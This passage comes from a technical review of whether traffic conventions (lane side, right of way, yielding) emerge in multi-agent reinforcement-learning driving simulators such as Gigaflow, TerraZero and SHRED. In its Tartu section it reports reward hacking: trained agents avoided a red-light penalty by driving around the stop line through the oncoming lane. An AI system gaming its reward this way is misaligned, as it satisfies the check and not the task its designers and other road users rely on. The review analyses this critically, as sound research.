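Vehicles kept to their lanes more consistently with 25% or 50% noise (the share of rays dropped) than with perfect perception, but at 75% training converged poorly. A rough calculation suggests why. To judge another vehicle's speed, the network needs at least two distance readings from the last five time steps. If the vehicle is far enough away for only one ray to hit it, and rays drop out independently, the network gets two or more readings 98% of the time at 25% noise, 81% at 50% and 37% at 75%. At 75%, the agents can barely tell how others are moving,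 which makes it hard to learn anything from them. Noise also hid the intersection, and vehicles began to slow down long before they reached it.

Hodgson and Knudsen's ring fits this account, since cars there could also do without a convention if they dodged one another well enough. The two models work very differently, so their agreement gives the account some support. It is also a reason to be wary of simulators with perfect sensors, because their agents may never need rules that matter on real roads.

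### First come, first served

The right-of-way result comes closest to a priority convention between vehicles. Pal and colleagues argue that serving vehicles in order of arrival minimises the average wait when all of them need about the same time to cross. Let $t_a$ be the time at which a vehicle arrives at the intersection and $t_d$ the time at which it leaves. Vehicle $j$ breaks vehicle $i$'s priority if

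$$(t_a)_i < (t_a)_j \quad \text{and} \quad (t_d)_i > (t_d)_j,$$

that is, if $i$ arrives first but leaves after $j$. (The printed definition has the same inequalities but names $i$ as the offender, which must be a slip.) On an intersection taken from nuScenes, the trained vehicles respected first-come order in 85.25 ± 8.9% of cases.

That figure means little unless we know how often the order would hold with no convention. Pal and colleagues don't report this baseline, and it could be high. If two vehicles take equally long to cross and neither affects the other, the first to arrive always leaves first. This is also true of two vehicles in single file on one track, because the one behind cannot overtake. Only pairs that would otherwise reach a conflict point together need a convention to decide which goes first.

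Suppose that a share $c$ of pairs are in real conflict and chance decides who goes first, while all other pairs keep their order automatically. First-come order then holds in a share $1 - c/2$ of cases. If $c$ is 29.5%, this share is 85.25%, so vehicles with no priority convention would produce the reported result. The same result would be strong evidence for a convention if nearly every pair was in conflict.

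The measure rose during training, along with the share of vehicles that reached their destinations, so learning had some effect. But smoother driving could also explain the rise, because vehicles that learn to cross without needless stops will leave in order of arrival more often. Counting only pairs on a collision course would separate the two explanations. Even then, arrival order might reflect another cue, such as speed, since faster vehicles tend to arrive earlier and clear the intersection sooner.

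### An intersection where either road could win

Mashayekhi and colleagues measured arbitrariness directly, by running the same simulation 1,000 times. Their intersection is a small grid on which cars move one cell per tick of the clock. Each car sees only the three cells to its left, front and right. When two cars are about to enter the same cell, each chooses to go or stop. A car that goes while the other stops scores 5, and if both go each scores −6. A car that stops scores

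$$\max(-d^{1.1},\ -6),$$

where $d$ is the number of ticks it has already waited.

With equal traffic on both roads, north-south cars learned to go and east-west cars to stop in 508 of 1,000 runs, and the reverse happened in the other 492. A fair coin tossed 1,000 times typically lands heads between about 484 and 516 times, so the split is what chance would give. The outcome of each run depended on whether north-south or east-west cars happened to go more often. Cars pass on what they have learned to newcomers travelling in the same direction, so a small early difference can persist and grow even though individual cars soon leave.

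No run ended with a rule based on side of approach, such as "yield to the car on your right", although such a rule would have resolved the same conflicts. *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems* (2017) found that giving way to the right and giving way to the left were both stable in simulated encounters between two cars. Pooling experience by direction of travel probably led Mashayekhi and colleagues' cars to use direction as the cue. Either road could gain priority during training, but the set-up seems to have limited the kind of rule that could appear.

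With equal traffic, chance decided which road gained priority. When north-south traffic was 30% heavier, north-south cars gained it, which kept the average delay lower than the opposite order would have. After 44,000 ticks, the researchers reversed the imbalance, and east-west cars took over priority within about 6,000 ticks. The first convention had taken about 25,000 ticks to form. On O'Connor's scale, the convention at this intersection was highly arbitrary with equal traffic and much less so with unequal traffic.

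This looks encouraging for efficiency, since an inefficient convention could last indefinitely in the seconds-lost version of the crossing game. The reward probably explains the difference. In that game, the penalty for yielding is always far smaller than the penalty for a crash. Here the penalty for stopping grows with the wait, and after six ticks it equals the penalty for a collision. A car stuck in a long queue then loses nothing by going, much as in Grafen's argument about animals that would never get a territory by deferring. Pressure from the busier road can therefore break the old convention. With a fixed penalty for stopping, the agents might have kept it.

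Giving one road priority also means that cars on the other are consistently delayed. Mashayekhi and colleagues addressed this by adding a "guilt" penalty, which lowers the value of going when the other car has been delayed much more. They switched it on only after a convention had formed. The number of cars with the longest delay, six ticks, fell from 650 to 425. The busier road's priority emerged in the simulation, but the exception for cars with long delays was a designed rule.

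### Merging among past versions of the same driver

Cars in those two intersection studies mostly had to decide when to go. Tang (2019), in *Towards Learning Multi-agent Negotiations via Self-Play*, studied a harder problem, a "zipper merge" in which some cars on the left need to move right while most cars on the right need to move left, within a short stretch of road. The policy receives an overhead image of the road and exact measurements of the eight nearest vehicles, and it controls steering, acceleration and turn signals.

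Training had three stages. The policy first learned among rule-based drivers, which follow the car in front and change lanes when they find a large enough gap. In the second stage, it shared the road with rule-based drivers, first-stage policies and copies of itself. The third stage added second-stage policies. Tang kept adding kinds of driver because a policy trained against only one kind learns to exploit it. If the rule-based drivers always yield, for instance, the policy becomes extremely aggressive, which is dangerous among drivers that don't yield.

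The headline result is a rise in successful merges from 63% to over 98%, but the 63% is the success rate of the rule-based drivers, not of an early version of the learned policy. The results by stage, as percentages of 250 trials, show more clearly what self-play added.

| Driver tested | Among rule-based drivers | Among half rule-based, half first-stage | Among the final mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 62.8 | – | – |
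| First stage | 94.8 | 77.2 | – |
| Second stage | 96.0 | 91.2 | – |
| Third stage | 93.2 | 94.8 | 98.2 |

Most of the headline gain came before self-play, when the first-stage policy reached 94.8%. The middle column shows what self-play added. When half the other cars were copies of itself, the first-stage policy did much worse, and its collision rate rose from 4.0% to 12.4%. Later stages recovered nearly all of that loss. The rule-based drivers rarely crashed (0.8%) and mostly failed by not reaching their destinations.

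The 98.2% success rate comes from a population in which nine cars in ten ran one of the learned policies. Among rule-based drivers alone, the same policy succeeded in 93.2% of trials and crashed in 6.0%. The gap could exist because the learned policies shared habits that rule-based drivers lacked, or because rule-based drivers are more dangerous to drive among. Tang observed that rule-based drivers were at fault in most of their collisions with learned policies. Cross-play, in which policies from independent training runs are tested together, would help to separate these explanations.

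Tang illustrates yielding and signalling with sequences of still images. In one, a car turns on its signal and waits for its neighbour to accelerate before merging. In another, a car brakes hard to let an aggressive rule-based driver through. Signalling carries a small penalty, so the policy presumably gained something from it. But Tang doesn't count how often cars yielded, analyse which cues determined which car yielded, or test whether other cars responded to the signals. The study is evidence that self-play can teach cars to give way when they need to, but it doesn't establish that they followed a priority convention.

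### What the set-ups supplied

The checklist of places where design can enter gives quite different results for the three simulations of intersections and merging.

| | Pal and colleagues | Mashayekhi and colleagues | Tang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Equal crash penalties; delay costs; returns summed over all agents | Stopping costs more the longer a car waits | Large crash penalty; bonus for speed; penalty for leaving the lane centre |
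| Map | Road edges, a central line and traffic lights | Grid with fixed lanes | Lanes traced from a real merge |
| Observations | Distances over five time steps; value of the light | Three neighbouring cells | Road image; motion and turn signals of nearby cars |
| Movement | Fixed track, or a path chosen at the start | Go or stop | Free steering and acceleration |
| Starting positions | Random | Steady arrivals from four directions | Random choice of three road segments |
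| Human data | None in training | None | None, but rule-based drivers signal and look for gaps |
| Sharing | One network | Experience pooled by direction of travel | Copies and past versions of one policy |

Tang's cars provide little evidence about the origin of lanes, because they were rewarded for staying in the centre of one. The meaning of their turn signals may not be emergent either, because they trained alongside rule-based drivers that already used signals. Pal and colleagues' lanes are much stronger evidence, because driving on the left would have earned the same reward. However, each vehicle in their simulation fixed its path at the start and could not change lanes later.

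Small simulations like these can show that a convention can arise without a rule that prescribes it. They also take so little computing time that researchers can run them a thousand times, or rerun them with one factor changed, neither of which is possible on a public road. Mashayekhi and colleagues used repeated runs to measure arbitrariness, and Pal and colleagues varied single factors to isolate the effects of noise and density.

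The simulations are much weaker as predictions. A convention that forms among eight vehicles at one intersection may fail with blind corners, cyclists or a mixture of junctions that favour different rules. None of the three studies includes a human driver or a slow robot that must share a crossing with cars. Success within one trained population also doesn't show that it is compatible with others, as populations that have learned to drive on opposite sides clash when paired.

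Pal and colleagues noted that their agents learned slowly on maps much larger than the vehicles, because they received most of their reward only on arrival. *Nocturne* (2022) presented a larger simulator that takes its vehicles' goals from recorded driving, but still described human-like conventions as something that better agents might develop. By August 2026, *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* had tested a self-play policy on a map of the city of Tartu, where hiding the stop lines changed who yielded in only one scenario.

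## Large-scale self-play and which traffic rules it produces

Most of the simulations described so far covered one intersection or one stretch of road. Since 2025, researchers have also trained simulated drivers by self-play across whole towns, giving them far more experience than a human driver gets in a lifetime. The resulting policies keep to their lanes, stop at most red lights and take turns when merging. However, these simulators contain marked lanes, working lights and penalties for breaking rules, so much of this behaviour may come from the designers' choices.

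### How Gigaflow trains its drivers

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Gigaflow, a simulator that their team at Apple built for large-scale self-play. It runs 38,400 small worlds at once on eight graphics processors, with up to 150 road users in each. Gigaflow uses batched simulation, which stores the positions and speeds of all road users in large arrays so that a single operation can move every vehicle. It draws no images, and it calculates what the map looks like from each spot before training begins. One hour of computing produces 7.2 million km of driving. The full run took just under ten days and covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving at an average of 19 km/h.

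The worlds are variants of eight synthetic town maps from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Gigaflow stretches, shears and mirrors these maps to make 128 versions. Each agent starts at a random place on the road and heads for a random destination, often through one or more waypoints.

One neural network controls all of Gigaflow's agents, which range from 0.8 to 7 metres in length and differ in top speed, acceleration and steering response. The smallest agents stand in for pedestrians, although they steer like cars and their top speed is never below 13 m/s. *SHRED* (2026) presents a later system that gives vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians separate dynamics and rewards. Gigaflow also makes up to 5% of agents occasionally fail to see other vehicles and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason.

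Agents also differ in their reward functions. At the start of each episode, every agent draws its own weights for most of the reward terms, and the network receives these weights as inputs along with the agent's observations. Agents learn to take risks when their collision weight is low and to be careful when it is high. After training, a user can choose a driving style by setting the weights. Agents observe the position, size and velocity of nearby road users, but not their weights or destinations.

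Because of these hidden differences, two agents in identical positions may act differently, but the differences alone don't settle who goes first. Suppose that in the original crossing game, each party's crash penalty is not a fixed 10 but a random number between 0 and 20, known only to that party. In equilibrium, each party goes if its own penalty is below 5, which happens a quarter of the time. Both then go in 6% of encounters and both yield in 56%, which is not much better than choosing at random. The differences become useful once they affect how agents move. For example, a reckless agent brakes late, so the other party can see that it isn't slowing down.

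### What the reward pays for

Gigaflow's reward has ten parts:

- Goals: +1 for reaching a waypoint or the destination.
- Collisions: a penalty of $\alpha + 0.1v$, where $\alpha$ is the agent's weight, between 0 and 3, and $v$ is its speed in m/s.
- Leaving the road: a penalty between 0 and 3.
- Comfort: a penalty of up to 0.1 for each hard acceleration or sudden change in acceleration.
- Lane direction: a small penalty for facing against the direction of the lane.
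- Lane position: a small penalty for straying from a preferred line near the centre of the lane.
- Forward speed: a small reward for moving along the lane at more than 2.5 m/s.
- Reversing: a small penalty.
- Stop lines: a penalty between 0 and 1 for a violation.
- Time: a tiny penalty at each time step, except when the agent is standing still.

The reward has no term for yielding or order of passing. Unlike Pal and colleagues' agents, each agent maximises only its own reward, so it gains nothing from the time its yielding saves others. Delay matters mainly because training discounts later rewards by 0.1% for each step of 0.3 seconds. A five-second wait therefore reduces the value of a reward of 1 by about 0.017, whereas a crash at 10 m/s reduces even the most reckless agent's reward by 1. Because a crash loses so much more than a wait, "faster first" and "slower first" should both be stable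 at ordinary speeds, and the reward does not determine which one the agents adopt.

In their main text, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues list penalties for running "red lights or stop signs", but in the appendix they describe the stop-line term as a penalty for crossing a stop line at a red light. They kept both statements in the version published at a machine learning conference later in 2025. They did penalise crossing a stop line on red, but it is unclear from what they wrote whether they also penalised ignoring a stop sign.

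Gigaflow's test results in CARLA suggest that training gave its policy an incentive to stop at stop signs. CARLA requires drivers to stop at these signs even if the junction is empty, and the policy almost never broke this rule. Without such an incentive, it would probably have driven through many empty junctions. However, the team had to translate CARLA's observations into Gigaflow's format and could have presented stop signs to the policy as red lights, which would also explain the result.

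Gigaflow's traffic lights differ from those in Pal and colleagues' simulator. Gigaflow randomises the timing of each light independently, removes some lights and disables all of them in a fifth of episodes. Agents can therefore infer little from a green light about what crossing traffic will do, and they have little reason to obey a red light apart from the penalty. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also kept red lights to ten seconds or less in training, because longer waits could have made it worthwhile to accept the penalty and drive on.

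### Gigaflow's scores and the interactions it produced

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one policy on three outside benchmarks without further training, and it beat the best earlier result on each. On Longest6, a set of long CARLA routes, it scored 92 out of 100, against 83 for the best earlier driver. On nuPlan, which reconstructs scenes from recorded driving in four cities, it scored 93.8 against 92.2. On Waymax, a simulator based on driving recorded by the robotaxi company Waymo, it scored 99.2 against 94.3, although the team devised that overall score. In 44,097 Waymax scenarios it had 187 collisions, and the team judged that the policy could have avoided only five.

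These results are impressive for a policy that never saw human driving, but they provide little evidence about priority conventions. No human controlled the other cars in these tests, although Cusumano-Towner and colleagues describe the policy as driving among human drivers. In Waymax, for example, the other cars follow paths that people drove, but a formula called the Intelligent Driver Model sets their speed. The formula makes a car accelerate to its preferred speed unless something is in the way. If the policy pushes in front of such a car, the car will usually brake, whether or not a human driver would have.

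The team's reliability figure has a similar limitation, because it shows only how well the policy coordinates with itself. In a long simulated test among copies of itself, with the weights set for careful driving, the policy averaged 3 million km between incidents. Drivers in the United States average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash.

A separate test compared simulated traffic with recorded traffic. Gigaflow scored 0.62 for realism, and the best model trained on human data scored 0.66. On the same scale, the recorded drivers score 0.72 and a policy that never moves scores 0.50. Gigaflow's traffic was fairly realistic, though it matched human speeds less well than most of the imitation-based models did.

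Cusumano-Towner and colleagues describe several interactions that appeared without scripted scenarios. Agents performed zipper merges, got through crowded roundabouts and intersections without signals, resolved occasional gridlocks, and made multi-point turns to get around accidents.

One experiment tracked how cars learned to merge when an obstruction closed all but one lane of a highway. The same policy controlled every car. After 100 million time steps of experience, summed over all agents, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they avoided collisions, but only those on the right got past the obstruction. After 5 billion, cars in the leftmost lane still usually failed. After 100 billion, every car got through in each of 100 trials. The policy needed ten times as much experience to master a harder test, in which three streams of traffic had to merge without lights.

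These tests show that the agents found some way to take turns, but not what decided the order, because nobody counted whether the faster car, the car on the right or the car already in the lane went first. In another test, the policy turned left in front of a scripted oncoming car when that car gave way, and waited when the car kept going. At least in that scene, the policy was responding to what the other car was visibly doing. That makes sense in a population where some agents are reckless or blind, because insisting on a fixed right of way would cause crashes.

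Gigaflow's network also has no memory. It receives only the current state of the scene, so when two cars are stopped at an intersection, it has no record of which arrived first. It could learn an order based on speed, size or position, but not a full version of "first come, first served".

### Training on the streets of Tartu

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, three researchers at the University of Tartu try to reproduce Gigaflow's approach on a detailed map of their city in Estonia, where they hope to deploy a self-driving car. The map has 436 km of drivable lanes. In each episode, 32 agents start in a 200-by-200-metre area, along with parked vehicles and pedestrians who cross along fixed paths.

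The rewards resemble Gigaflow's. Agents receive 0.25 at each waypoint and small rewards for staying near the centre of the road, facing along the lane and moving forward. They are penalised for hitting another vehicle, hitting the edge of the road, crossing a red light and accelerating too hard. Most of the weights vary between agents and are inputs to the policy. The Tartu team left out any penalty at stop lines because its map does not distinguish stop signs from the much more common yield signs.

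Lower collision weights led to more crashes. At 10 m/s, an agent with a collision weight of 0.05 loses 0.1 in a crash, less than it earns at one waypoint. Agents with weights below 0.1 were involved in 49% of collisions, although only 19% of random pairs would include such an agent. The other driver's weight made little difference, so a careful driver could do little to protect itself from a reckless one, whichever had priority.

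The two Tartu policies scored between 17 and 30 on three sets of CARLA routes, while Gigaflow scored between 92 and 99. The better Tartu policy came closer in Waymax, with 96.4 against Gigaflow's 99.2. The Tartu networks were about a tenth of the size of Gigaflow's and had much less experience, 57 simulated years for one policy and 630 for the other. They had also never seen CARLA's maps.

The low CARLA scores mostly reflect wrong turns, blocked cars and broken rules. Of the two versions, the one with fewer collisions had only 15 with other vehicles and one with a pedestrian across all the tests. Two of those collisions happened because it failed to yield at a four-way stop. Drivers at such junctions normally go in order of arrival, but this version could not have remembered that order because it also received only the current state of the scene.

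Some of the cars were blocked because both parties yielded. The policy would pull out to pass a stopped vehicle while another car was approaching. Both cars braked, and neither then did anything to resolve the standoff. When the policy drove among copies of itself, the other car would help resolve such standoffs, but CARLA's rule-based cars did not.

### Rules the Tartu agents followed, missed and dodged

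The Tartu team watched recordings of 117 times the policy broke CARLA's stop-sign rule. In 62%, the policy didn't need to deal with any other vehicle, so it had little reason to stop. In another 24%, it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the line. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. These figures cover only violations, so they don't show how often the policy yielded correctly.

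The policy thus treated a stop sign much like an unmarked junction, stopping mainly when another vehicle was coming. This is sensible if the only aim is to avoid a crash, and it is what the team wanted at yield signs. But the law requires vehicles to stop at a stop sign even when nobody is coming, and the policy did not learn to do this without a reward for it.

The training simulator penalizes running a red light only when a car touches the stop line, which covers only the lane entering the junction. Of 110 red-light violations that the team inspected, about 84% happened because CARLA applies a stricter test than the training simulator to cars that have already crossed the line when the light changes. In the other 16%, the policy avoided the training simulator's penalty by driving around the end of the stop line in the oncoming lane and continuing through the red light.

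This is reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. The agents had learned to avoid touching a certain line at certain times. If they had stopped at red lights because they expected crossing traffic to go, driving around the line would not have helped them. As in Gigaflow, the lights changed independently of one another, so red and green could not work as a convention between drivers.

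The policy did better at choosing lanes. In 128 scenarios, a car started in the wrong lane for its next turn, and in 127 of them it moved to the correct lane before turning. It usually moved over early for right turns but waited until one to three seconds before left turns. This behaviour may not be an emergent rule, because training rewarded agents for taking legal paths through junctions. The team had generated the training routes from a graph of legal lane connections, and agents received waypoint rewards only when they passed within one to three metres of points on those routes. Turning from the wrong lane also risks a collision, which is another reason to change lanes first.

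The pedestrian results are more mixed. When a pedestrian stood waiting at a crosswalk, the policy stopped the car in 39% of 64 scenarios. When the team made the pedestrian walk across, the car stopped before the crosswalk in 14% of scenarios and drove across behind the pedestrian in 71%, so the pedestrian went first in 85%. In the remaining 15%, the car passed in front.

Driving behind someone who has already crossed the vehicle's path hardly counts as yielding, since any driver that avoids collisions would do it, and it may not require slowing down. As in Pal and colleagues' simulator, the pedestrians never gave way, so a convention of pedestrians yielding to vehicles could not form. Stopping for a waiting pedestrian is more interesting, because there was no immediate danger of a collision. The agents may have learned that people at the kerb often step out. But at a rate of 39%, the stopping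 is too irregular for a pedestrian to rely on.

Hitting a pedestrian may not have reduced the agents' reward. The listed rewards include penalties for collisions with vehicles and the road border, but not with pedestrians. The agents may have avoided pedestrians because the simulator counted pedestrians as vehicles, or because they avoided any small moving object.

The Tartu researchers suggest adding rewards for rules that did not appear. For rules that are hard to express as a reward, they propose adding human data to self-play, as in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026).

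### TerraZero and driving on the left

*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger claim about an emergent convention. TerraZero is a simulator and training system from the company Applied Intuition that trains policies on maps of real streets but without human demonstrations. The paper reports that policies trained only where people drive on the right could drive on the left in Singapore, and it calls this emergent.

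TerraZero differs from Gigaflow by adding rule-based cars, parked and crashed vehicles, roadworks, and pedestrians who cross both at crosswalks and elsewhere. Wu and colleagues say that these additions help prevent the symmetrical outcomes that can arise when one policy trains only against itself. Because the rule-based cars follow fixed rules, some of the yielding that the learning agents acquire may be a response to how the designers programmed those cars.

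The system scored 94.2 on the nuPlan benchmark, slightly above Gigaflow's 93.8. On InterPlan, which adds roadworks, accidents and jaywalkers to nuPlan scenes, it scored 70.9, while the best earlier planner scored 63.7. As with Gigaflow, these scores measure safety and progress, not who yields to whom.

Wu and colleagues tested how well the training carried over by training five policies on different sets of maps and trying each in several places. Four of the five sets contained only right-hand traffic. In Singapore, where traffic keeps left, the policy trained on American cities scored 0.747 for realism, and a policy whose training included Singapore scored 0.748. A policy that had only memorised "keep right" would have failed badly there.

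The policies did not have to work out which side to use, however, because the simulator supplied that information in several ways:

- Each map contains lanes with a direction of travel, and in Singapore those directions already follow left-hand traffic.
- Agents observe the direction of nearby lane segments relative to their own heading.
- The training reward penalises vehicles for deviating from the direction of the nearest lane.
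- In training, agents start in a lane, facing the right way, and their goals lie further along connected lanes.
- In the Singapore test, vehicles started where real ones had been, which was normally on the left.

An agent that has learned to follow the direction of the lane will drive on the left in Singapore without learning a new convention. Wu and colleagues draw nearly the same conclusion, writing that the policy follows the local lane layout instead of a fixed side. The result is good evidence of generalisation, since turns across oncoming traffic are also reversed in Singapore and the policy still handled them. But the side of the road came from the map, which reflects a choice people made when they built the streets.

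Gigaflow provides even weaker evidence of an emergent convention for which side of the road to drive on. Its training maps include mirror images, which turn right-hand traffic into left-hand traffic, so the policy had probably practised both. Pal and colleagues' small simulation remains the better evidence on this point.

TerraZero is also clearer than Gigaflow about stop signs. A vehicle must stay below a certain speed for a set time before it may cross the line. The penalty for a violation is 5 points, while the direct penalty for a crash at 10 m/s is at most 4. Running a red light has a separate penalty. No term rewards yielding to another vehicle.

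### Which behaviours are emergent

The table compares what the three systems supplied with what appeared.

| Behaviour | Did the reward or map pay for it? | Did it appear? |
|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | Yes in all three. The maps supplied lanes and directions, and the rewards favoured following them. | Yes, including on the left in Singapore. |
| Stopping at red lights | Yes in all three, through a penalty. | Almost always with Gigaflow. Tartu's agents sometimes drove around the line. TerraZero reported no separate rate. |
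| Stopping at stop signs | Unclear for Gigaflow, no for Tartu, yes for TerraZero. | Almost always with Gigaflow. Mainly when another vehicle was coming with Tartu. TerraZero showed examples but no rate. |
| Yielding to vehicles at crossings | No term for yielding in any of them, only penalties for crashes. | Yes with Gigaflow and Tartu, though with some failures among rule-based cars. TerraZero did not measure it. |
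| Yielding to pedestrians | Only a collision penalty with Gigaflow and TerraZero. No pedestrian term listed for Tartu. | Inconsistently with Tartu. TerraZero showed examples. Gigaflow hit few pedestrians, but its team did not measure yielding. |

Lane keeping and stopping at red lights are designed rules in these systems. The reward specified what to do, although the agents still had to learn how to do it, which is difficult. Stop signs allow a rough comparison, because TerraZero rewarded agents for stopping and Tartu did not. The Tartu agents never learned to stop at an empty junction. This is not a controlled experiment, since the systems differ in many other ways, but the result fits the theory. Stopping at an empty junction delays the agent without preventing a crash, so self-play gives agents no incentive to do it.

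The Tartu agents' yielding to pedestrians emerged in the sense that it was not directly rewarded. It doesn't meet the definition of a convention, because pedestrians who never react leave the agents only one safe response, and the agents did not regularly stop for waiting pedestrians.

Yielding between vehicles at crossings and merges is the only one of the five behaviours that can count as emergent in the strict sense. No reward term or line of code set the order of passing, and either order could have worked. The Tartu team found that hiding the stop lines from its agents hardly changed which vehicle yielded, so the agents were probably using some other cue.

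Even in large-scale self-play, the evidence for yielding is stronger than the evidence for a convention. None of the three teams trained a policy repeatedly to see whether the order of passing changed. Mashayekhi and colleagues could run their small intersection 1,000 times. That many runs would be very expensive at this scale, but a few are affordable. At Gigaflow's stated cost of less than $5 per million km, a full run costs about $8,000, so ten would cost about $80,000. Testing the ten policies on the same crossings, and then against one another, would show whether they had all learned the same order.

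## Simulations that mix fast vehicles with slower robots and other road users

Gigaflow's agents vary in size but all move like cars, so they are much more alike than the car and the delivery robot at the unmarked crossing. Researchers have simulated unequal road users in two settings. In one, robots, pedestrians and cyclists share a space with one another or with cars. In the other, automated cars drive among human-driven ones.

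### A passing side that depended on size and speed

In *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Everett and colleagues (2017) examined CADRL, an earlier policy they had trained only to reach a goal quickly without collisions. Its agents are discs that move across an open floor. Each knows its own goal and preferred speed and observes the other agent's position, velocity and radius, but not its goal.

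Two identical agents that swapped places both moved to the right, although the reward favoured neither side. They still moved right when the researchers shifted the starting positions slightly, but with a larger shift they passed on the left because that path was shorter and smoother.

Two agents of different sizes and preferred speeds also passed on the left, even though they met head-on. A pedestrian who normally keeps right, by contrast, will also keep right for a child or a jogger. Chen and colleagues trace the difference to the network's inputs. The network receives position, velocity, size and goal together, and training doesn't require it to break ties by position alone. It can use any combination of these inputs that sends the two agents to compatible sides. The outcome also depended heavily on the network's initial weights and the random encounters in its training.

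An emergent convention can therefore combine several cues in ways people would not guess. Someone who had watched only equal robots pass one another would have predicted the wrong passing side for an unequal pair.

Chen and colleagues then trained a new network on groups of up to four agents. They tested it on random two-agent encounters and their mirror images, to balance left and right. Without any reward for choosing a side, the agents followed the right-handed pattern in 90% of head-on meetings, 68% of crossings and 37% of overtakings. They tended to keep right when meeting head-on but also to overtake on the right, a combination that drivers don't normally follow in any country. ORCA, a hand-written formula for avoiding collisions, followed the right-handed pattern close to 50% of the time in all three situations.

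### A penalty for the wrong side

To produce human passing rules, Chen and colleagues added a small penalty for breaking them. They reasoned that it is hard to specify exactly how people move around one another, but easy to specify what counts as a violation. In the right-handed version, an agent pays the penalty in three situations:

- An oncoming agent is 1 to 4 metres ahead and up to 2 metres to its right.
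- A slower agent heading the same way is up to 3 metres ahead and up to 1 metre to its left.
- Another agent less than 2 metres away is moving across its path from left to right.

Agents trained with this penalty followed the right-handed pattern in 98% of head-on meetings, 85% of crossings and 83% of overtaking maneuvers. Agents trained with a mirrored penalty followed the left-handed pattern almost as consistently. Following the rules only slightly increased the average delay relative to a straight run at the preferred speed, from 0.27 seconds to about 0.3.

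Even with the penalty, policies could still pass on the wrong side after 2,000 training episodes unless the team reflected some of the training paths to give the network examples of passing on the other side. With reflection, training took about 700 episodes. This fits the prediction from game theory that agents can get stuck in one convention even if the reward favours another.

The team also ran the right-handed policy on a robot that moved through a busy university building at 1.2 m/s, about walking pace. On average, ten people a minute came within 2 metres of it. In ten runs, the safety driver never had to intervene. The robot generally passed on the right and overtook on the left, but the researchers had designed these rules and put them in the reward.

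### Vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians trained together

Chen and colleagues' agents differ in size and speed but not in how they move. In October 2026, researchers at Applied Intuition and the University of California, Berkeley, released *SHRED*, which goes further by training vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists together in the TerraZero simulator, without human demonstrations. All three types share the part of the network that processes the scene, but each has its own memory, output for choosing actions and estimate of future reward.

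| | Vehicle | Pedestrian | Cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top speed | 10 to 30 m/s | 3 m/s | 7 to 13 m/s |
| What the agent controls | Changes in forward and sideways acceleration | Acceleration and turning, or an instant stop | Acceleration and steering |
| Collision penalty | 2 to 4, plus 0.1 per m/s; doubled for hitting a pedestrian | 0.5 to 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Preferred place | Centre of the lane | Off the road, except at crosswalks | Edge of the lane |

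SHRED's design removes two obstacles to priority conventions. Its agents have memory, so they can track who reached a junction first, which Gigaflow's agents could not. Its pedestrians learn instead of following a script, so either "cars first" or "pedestrians first" could emerge.

*SHRED* reports a realism score of 0.631 on a benchmark that compares simulated traffic with 10,000 recorded scenes. Gigaflow scored 0.619, but the comparison is slightly uneven because a script controlled its pedestrians in that test. A homogeneous version of SHRED, in which all road users had the same movement model, rewards and network parts, scored 0.604. These differences of 0.012 and 0.027 are modest compared with the 0.09 gap between SHRED and recorded traffic.

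The comparison with the homogeneous version is more informative because the same team trained both. Removing the differences between road users reduced realism most for vehicles, from 0.641 to 0.614. So vehicles drove more realistically when pedestrians and cyclists moved and behaved in their own ways.

It is harder to tell which difference mattered. On a later edition of the benchmark, the full system scored 0.721. The score fell to 0.718 when all agents had the same movement model, and to 0.714 when they had the same rewards. With both changes it fell to 0.686, a much larger drop than the two separate losses combined. But that version also merged the separate network parts, which could explain much of the drop.

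A second experiment compared SHRED with a version that learned only to drive vehicles, among scripted pedestrians and no cyclists. On the official set of 80 InterPlan scenes, the full system scored 67.5 and the vehicle-only version scored 54.2. Practice with pedestrians who respond seems to help a driver in difficult encounters. But it isn't essential for a high score, since TerraZero reported 70.9 on InterPlan.

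### Which kinds of yielding SHRED rewarded

SHRED's reward encourages several behaviours that resemble yielding. A pedestrian loses between 0.5 and 2 points for each second on the road outside a crosswalk, while reaching a goal earns only 1 point. A pedestrian who takes five seconds to cross outside a crosswalk therefore loses at least 2.5 points, whereas waiting at the kerb carries no direct penalty. Cyclists earn a small bonus for riding near the edge of the lane, where they obstruct cars less. Vehicles receive a double penalty for hitting a pedestrian.

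No reward term specifies who goes first at a crosswalk, a junction or a merge, so the order of passing could be emergent. However, the doubled penalty favors pedestrians going first over cars. If a car with an average collision weight hits a pedestrian at 10 m/s, the car loses 8 points and the pedestrian loses 1.25 on average, whereas in a real crash the pedestrian would be hurt more. This gives cars a much stronger reason to yield than pedestrians have early in training, when neither can predict what the other will do. Either order could still be stable once established, because both parties lose more in a crash than in a short wait.

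The movement models, by contrast, favour "cars first". With average settings, a SHRED vehicle travelling at 10 m/s needs about 12 metres and 2.2 seconds to stop, whereas a pedestrian can stop within one 0.1-second time step. In a late encounter, only the pedestrian can still avoid the crash. Theory does not settle which of these effects is stronger, and the SHRED team did not count who yielded. The team acknowledges that richer right-of-way conventions may not emerge if the simulator and rewards don't capture them.

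The team did test for one kind of emergent order, in crowds. As it raised the number of pedestrians from 64 to 1,024, it found that they increasingly walked in groups and in the same direction as their neighbours, although the reward has no term for groups. But it compared them with pedestrians frozen in place, which is a weak baseline because SHRED's pedestrians head for goals along the same pavements and crosswalks. Pedestrians who ignored one another would still end up walking close together in similar directions if enough of them used the same pavement. Simulating pedestrians who walk to their goals but cannot see one another would show how much of the pattern comes from interaction.

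### Robot vehicles among simulated human drivers

In the other kind of mixed traffic, the vehicles are alike, but only some of them learn. The rest follow formulas that model human drivers. In *Emergent Behaviors in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, Wu, Kreidieh and colleagues (2017) applied reinforcement learning to such traffic on several small road networks, including one where the road crosses itself at an intersection.

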